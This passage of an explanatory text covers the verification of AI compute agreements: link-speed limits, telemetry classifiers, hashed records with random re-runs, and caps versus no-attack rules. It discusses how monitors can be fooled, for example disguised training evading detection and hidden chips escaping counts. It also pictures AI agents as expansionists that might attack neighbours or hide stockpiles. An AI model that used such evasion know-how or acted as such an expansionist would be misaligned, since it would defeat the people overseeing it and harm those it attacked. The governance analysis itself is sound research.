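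## Monitoring and limiting how compute is used

A cloud company that rents accelerators to an agent knows how many the agent is renting and can measure how heavily they are used. Neighbors could get similar information about the agent's own chips if the agent let them install measuring equipment or restrict how it connects the chips. Most proposals for this come from researchers who want governments to be able to check each other's compliance with a future AI treaty.

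*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's work into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the computations an owner declares happened as described and obeyed the rules. The second is to confirm that the owner did no other large computations, whether at a known site or a hidden one. The paper counts a computation as large if it would take thousands of advanced chips several months.

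### Slow links between groups of chips

Slow links between chips hold back training much more than inference, so an agreement could require owners to group their chips into pods, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between pods. Each pod could still answer customers' questions, but the owner would struggle to combine the pods to train a large model. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) trace this idea to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues, who called such a group a "fixed set".

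*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents slow links as more targeted than restricting who can get chips, but warns that they could also disrupt other kinds of work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that pods of about a hundred chips might be small enough to meet its goal of making large training runs about 100 times slower, so that a 100-day run would take 27 years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a more flexible version, with an adjustable cap on how many chips an owner could link, depending on what the owner had permission to do.

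The method relies on training requiring far more traffic than inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In training, several pods each work on their own copy of the model, and after every step they must combine their proposed changes to all the parameters, which come to 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If a step takes ten seconds and each pod sends and receives that amount, the pod must move roughly 270 gigabytes a second. For inference, a pod of 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens a second needs to move only about 1.4 megabytes a second.

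A link carrying ten megabytes a second would therefore be ample for this inference. Sending the changes from a single training step over the same link would take about a day and a half, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 accelerators each. When they trained a model with eight billion parameters across both servers, the traffic between them averaged one to three gigabytes a second. When they ran a finished language model, it averaged about ten kilobytes a second, roughly 100,000 times less than the lowest training figure. They also generated images and short videos. Images produced the most traffic of any inference job, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second would have allowed all the inference they tried but, they concluded, would have kept the training runs from finishing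 in a reasonable time.

They then tried a training method designed to need much less communication. It cut total traffic about a hundredfold, from over ten terabytes to around 100 gigabytes, but the remaining traffic came in easily visible bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the long-term value of link limits as increasingly questionable because such methods are improving quickly. An experiment with four chips and fairly small models cannot settle whether link limits will remain useful, but it shows that one well-known method would have been noticed in 2026.

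Slow links create a practical problem because the owner has to load a finished model into the pod before running it. Filling an H200's memory takes seconds over a fast link but would take 39 hours at one megabyte a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing exceptions for loading models, perhaps after a server that the inspector trusts has checked them. The delay could also help a worried neighbor. If the owner needed to load a different model to attack her, the link limit would lengthen the conversion time from seconds to more than a day. The limit would not help her if the owner only had to give the same model a different instruction.

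At best, a link limit shows that an owner is not training a large model across many pods. It doesn't show which finished model each pod is running or prevent training inside a pod. It may also be less effective against newer training methods that consist mostly of inference. In the 2026 prototype, the owner's own software reported the traffic, so only someone who already trusted the owner would believe the measurements. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a real agreement would need more secure equipment.

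### Telling training from other work by its physical effects

An inspector can also measure the chips without interfering with the links. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings once a second that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how fast data moves in and out. The readings do not include the model's parameters or the data it is processing, so an owner could share them without revealing much about its work.

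Training has physical effects that are hard to avoid. It involves running the model on a text and then working out how each parameter should change. The second step takes about twice as many calculations as the first, so training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text and uses correspondingly more energy.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They divided the recordings into 30-second windows and used them to build a random forest, a program that combines the answers of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether average power was above a certain level. They then tested the program on runs they had not used to build it.

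The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate. It correctly identified 98.9 percent of the training and misclassified about 3 percent of the other work as training. It also performed almost perfectly on types of chip that weren't used to build it, which matters because owners keep buying new types.

The researchers had disguised nearly half of the training runs. The program was right about 95 percent of the time on average when tested on kinds of disguise that were new to it, and almost always when the training used several chips. It did much worse when the researchers designed the disguise using detailed knowledge of an earlier version of the program. In the hardest of those tests, it recognized only 43 percent of the training.

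Even with an error rate of 3 percent, most alarms in a large data center could be false. Suppose an owner is running 1,000 jobs, of which ten are forbidden training runs. The program would flag nearly all of these and about 30 of the other 990 jobs, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false. An inspector could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but she would then miss more of the forbidden runs. It would be better for her to treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely, if the owner has agreed to let her.

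The readings also have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that their result holds only if secure hardware protects the readings on the chip and on their way to the inspector. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, are working on the harder case where the inspector can trust neither the chip nor the computer that contains it. They use the timing of calculations and the behavior of memory to estimate how heavily the chip is being used. This is cruder than telling training from inference.

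*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that rules on AI may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference as the two become more alike and developers get more out of models by giving them more computation at inference. For now, the readings can give an inspector good evidence that a chip is being used for training, but they don't show what is being trained.

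### Recording computations and re-running a sample

An inspector needs records of the computations to learn which model an owner ran and what it did. The owner will not want to hand these over, because they contain its customers' data and its own secrets. Several proposals try to solve this with hashes, which are short strings of characters that a standard formula produces from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one, but nobody can feasibly work backward from the hash to the data.

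Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how an inspection might work:

1. Devices on the data center's network cables copy the data going into and out of the computers.
2. The owner keeps the copies, and the inspector receives only their hashes. The owner can no longer change a record without her being able to tell.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the records behind them.
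4. The owner puts those records into a secure set of computers, cut off from outside networks, which confirms that they match the hashes and repeats the computations.
5. The inspector learns whether the results matched and whether the computation obeyed the rules, but nothing else.

Repeating a computation rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because different hardware and software can round differently. The method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore requires the hashes to match exactly but allows a small difference in the results.

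The inspector needs to check surprisingly few records. If 1 percent of them are false, a record chosen at random has a 99 percent chance of being true. The chance that *n* records are all true is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, so

*chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>*

| Records checked | If 1 percent are false | If 0.1 percent are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
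| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

An inspector needs about as many checks for a billion records as for a million, if the same share is false and the sample is much smaller than the total. But an owner with a billion records could do a lot of harm with a very small share of them. If only one record in 100,000 were false, the inspector would need about 300,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one. This may be feasible, because Cankaya expects an automated system to examine millions of computations a day. If the dangerous computation were a single record in a billion, the inspector would have to check nearly all of them for the same chance.

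Random checks can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. Cankaya relies on a principle from cryptography that an owner who wants to stay undetected will not cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the gain. An owner who would gain 10 by cheating and lose 50 if caught should be deterred by any chance above 20 percent. If cheating would make 1 percent of the owner's records false, checking 23 records at random is enough to raise the chance above that level. The principle fits a state that wants to stay in a treaty better than an agent that plans to attack next week, because the agent would have little to lose by being caught if its attack would succeed before anyone could respond.

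Honest owners will also fail a check sometimes. Suppose a true record fails one check in 10,000 because of a faulty chip or an error in the checking software. An inspector who checks 300 records a week, or 15,600 a year, will have a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, and cites the mistaken American confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of what ambiguous technical evidence can lead to.

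The whole system is still only a proposal, which Cankaya calls a working draft and has published to attract criticism. It should use existing parts and cost less than a tenth as much as the computers it monitors, and preferably less than a hundredth. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would hash all data entering or leaving a data center. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to develop a demonstration version.

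A successful re-run shows that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, but not that the owner recorded everything it did. To check that, the inspector has to compare the recorded work with the most that the owner's chips could have done. If a one-gigawatt site has 571,000 H200s and she can account for 99 percent of their work, the rest is equivalent to 5,710 chips working full time. That is still a large computation by Baker and colleagues' definition, and an attack might need much less.

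### What a verified computation leaves unexplained

None of these methods was designed to distinguish attack from defense. The first two mainly distinguish training from inference, and an agent could do either one to attack or to defend.

An agent's willingness to accept a limit on training could even mislead its neighbors into trusting an expansionist. Like the lock described earlier, a limit reassures neighbors only if an expansionist would lose more by accepting it than a security seeker would. But an expansionist whose current model is good enough to win might lose nothing, while a security seeker with a weaker model might refuse because the limit would keep it vulnerable.

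Recorded computations can come closer to revealing a purpose, because they show what the owner asked its model to do. Suppose a neighbor learns from the records that an agent has been looking for flaws in a program that only the neighbor uses. If 30 percent of expansionists and 3 percent of security seekers would do this (the numbers are invented), the neighbor should raise its estimate of the probability that the agent is an expansionist from 20 percent to 71 percent. But if both agents use the program, nearly every security seeker would have a reason to search it for flaws, so the neighbor would learn almost nothing from the same record.

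To draw even the first conclusion, she has to know what the agent was searching, so the inspection must reveal more than which model ran. An agreement could list forbidden uses for the secure computers to look for, but the two sides would have to write them as rules a computer could apply, such as a ban on searching certain programs. Baker and colleagues caution that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its political aim. For example, an agent could obey a ban on searching its neighbor's software and still be preparing to bomb the neighbor's power plant.

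An agent without employees would also be harder to inspect than a company. Baker and colleagues describe six broad ways to verify an agreement, each of which could in principle work alone:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept traffic between the chips
- sensors that measure things such as power
- programs that protect whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by other governments

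They say that the methods based on people are the closest to being ready, and that people will probably be able to circumvent the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. With an independent AI agent, there might be nobody to interview and no insider to report a violation, so its neighbors would have to depend on the technical methods, which need the most work.

### Why experts disagree about verifying AI agreements

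Vaynman and Volpe predicted in 2023 that efforts to control military AI would face insurmountable problems because AI would fall in what they call the dead zone. Only a system's code would show whether its use was military, and states would refuse to show each other that code because AI would be part of so many weapons and industries.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development and use in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. States would have to install monitoring hardware and jointly build a neutral data center, where computers could check confidential records without showing them to either side.

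Harack and colleagues reply directly to Vaynman and Volpe, saying that some earlier work judged verification politically infeasible without examining technology that protects privacy. Their most important difference is over whether a state has to reveal its secrets to an inspector to prove that it is complying. Vaynman and Volpe assume that it does, while Harack and colleagues assume that a computer can examine the secrets and report only whether the state complied. If that works, an inspection will reveal very little about a country's weapons, even if an AI system is part of every one.

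Harack and colleagues also think inspectors would learn less from visiting a data center than from visiting a military base. They would see the layout, equipment and cables, which are roughly what they came to see. This is less reassuring for an owner that fears an attack, because after Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers, even a building's location could be a valuable secret. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces would not want others to know where all their chips are, and discuss ways to monitor chips without revealing their exact location.

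The two groups are also partly discussing different agreements. Vaynman and Volpe mainly discuss military uses of AI, while the hopeful forecast is about computations in data centers. Harack and colleagues expect only limited success in verifying rules on AI weapons, even after five years of serious work. They say verifying limits on cyber weapons may be nearly impossible, because somebody could make one with a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware. They consider AI easier to verify because the most powerful systems need enormous data centers. Two AI agents that feared attacks through a network would be worried about something much closer to a cyber weapon.

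Another disagreement is about what governments will do. Vaynman and Volpe base their forecast on what states have accepted in the past. Harack and colleagues make several pessimistic assumptions about technology, including that owners will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. But their forecast depends on governments wanting verification enough to pay for it and to let rivals inspect the equipment. They acknowledge that without this political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable.

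Experiments since then favor the hopeful side on some technical points. In 2025 Harack and colleagues said that reliably classifying computations was still very difficult, even when nobody was hiding anything. A year later, Rahman and Tajdari classified them with 98 percent accuracy. But no government has tried to deceive these systems in a real dispute, and nobody has built the neutral data center. The technology for keeping secrets during an inspection may well weaken Vaynman and Volpe's argument about data centers, but it does less to weaken their argument about military AI in general.

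Even the hopeful forecast is about compliance with rules. Harack and colleagues accept that an observer who knows a data center's size and equipment still knows little about its owner's intent, because general-purpose hardware has many uses. They propose checking the computations, which can show whether an owner has kept a promise but not why the owner made it.

### Capping what everyone may hold

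An agreement can avoid the question of purpose by limiting how much computing power anyone may have. Inspectors would count chips or measure electricity use without needing to know what the chips were for. The naval treaties between the world wars took this approach by limiting warship tonnage.

Harack and colleagues argue that agreements tend to be more robust when they cover the sources of power, such as coal and steel, than when they cover the tanks made from them. Chips are convenient to control because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced ones, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate to check a legal limit on computing power. This advantage would disappear if an agent had its own chip factory and the machines to run it.

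How much safety a security seeker loses under a cap depends on the offense–defense balance. In the simplified contest used earlier, one dollar of defense offsets *d* dollars of attack. If *d* is 9, an agent that already matches its neighbor gains little safety from a bigger stockpile, so an equal cap takes little away from it. If *d* is 1 and both agents are capped at 10 units, each has a 50 percent chance of withstanding an attack. Either could do much better by building up to 40 while the other stayed at 10, but the other would probably build too. If both reached 40, each would be back at 50 percent after spending another 30 units, so a cap could leave both better off.

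The agent with several enemies has more to lose. Suppose four neighbors with ten units each attack it together, and it also has ten. Its chance of holding out is 69 percent if *d* is 9, but only 20 percent if *d* is 1. It could reasonably ask for a cap of forty units, but each neighbor would then face an agent with four times its own stockpile. Japan and the United States had the same kind of argument about cruisers. A cap removes the need to judge the purpose of a particular stockpile, but the parties may still argue about purpose when they decide how much each may hold.

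A security seeker also has to worry that others will secretly exceed the cap. If its neighbor declares ten units and hides ten more, the security seeker's chance of holding out falls from 50 to 33 percent if *d* is 1, and from 90 to 82 percent if *d* is 9. It should therefore insist on a good search for hidden chips before giving up any of its own chips.

Caps go out of date as technology improves. If a cap limits the number of chips, better chips and software let owners do more under it every year. If it limits computing power, *Keep the Future Human* points out that it will apply to smaller and smaller groups of chips as hardware gets faster, and eventually perhaps to a single chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given level of AI capability out of reach indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defenses. Limits on making and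 buying hardware could provide more time, but they call this option costly. A cap would also deny an agent the extra chips it wanted for other purposes, including serving paying customers and doing research unrelated to fighting.

### Forbidding attacks instead of limiting stockpiles

When a technology is in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend that states consider restricting what others do with it instead of what they own. AI agents could agree not to break into each other's computers or damage each other's power supplies, and let everyone own as many chips as they liked. No agent would need to inspect another's stockpile, because each could check its own machines for signs of an attack. The rule would also apply to an agent that owned its model, unlike a developer's restrictions on who may use a model that is good at hacking.

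Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the main disadvantage, which is that others can respond only after an attack has done its damage. A security seeker therefore has to survive the first attack. Suppose it and its neighbor have ten units each, and a surprise attack destroys half of the security seeker's stockpile. Its chance of holding out falls to 82 percent if *d* is 9 and 33 percent if *d* is 1. It also has to give up striking first, even if it expects an attack the next day, and breaking into its neighbor's computers to look for a warning.

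The rule is also hard to enforce if nobody knows who broke it. Harack and colleagues suggest this as one reason why wars between states are rare and cyberattacks are common. A country that sends an army across a border can expect its victim to recognize it and fight back, but a hacker may never be identified. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 30 if identified and punished. The threat of punishment deters the attacker only if it thinks the chance of being identified is more than one in three. If it thinks the chance is only 20 percent, the punishment has to be greater than 50. A heavier punishment also does more harm to a security seeker that others wrongly blame.

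Caps and rules against attack can conflict. A security seeker needs 20 units to keep an even chance against a neighbor with ten if *d* is 1 and a surprise attack would destroy half of what it owns. A cap of ten units would forbid this. Under the cap, it could try to protect its ten units by burying them or spreading them out. If an attack then destroyed only two, its chance of holding out would be 44 percent instead of 33.
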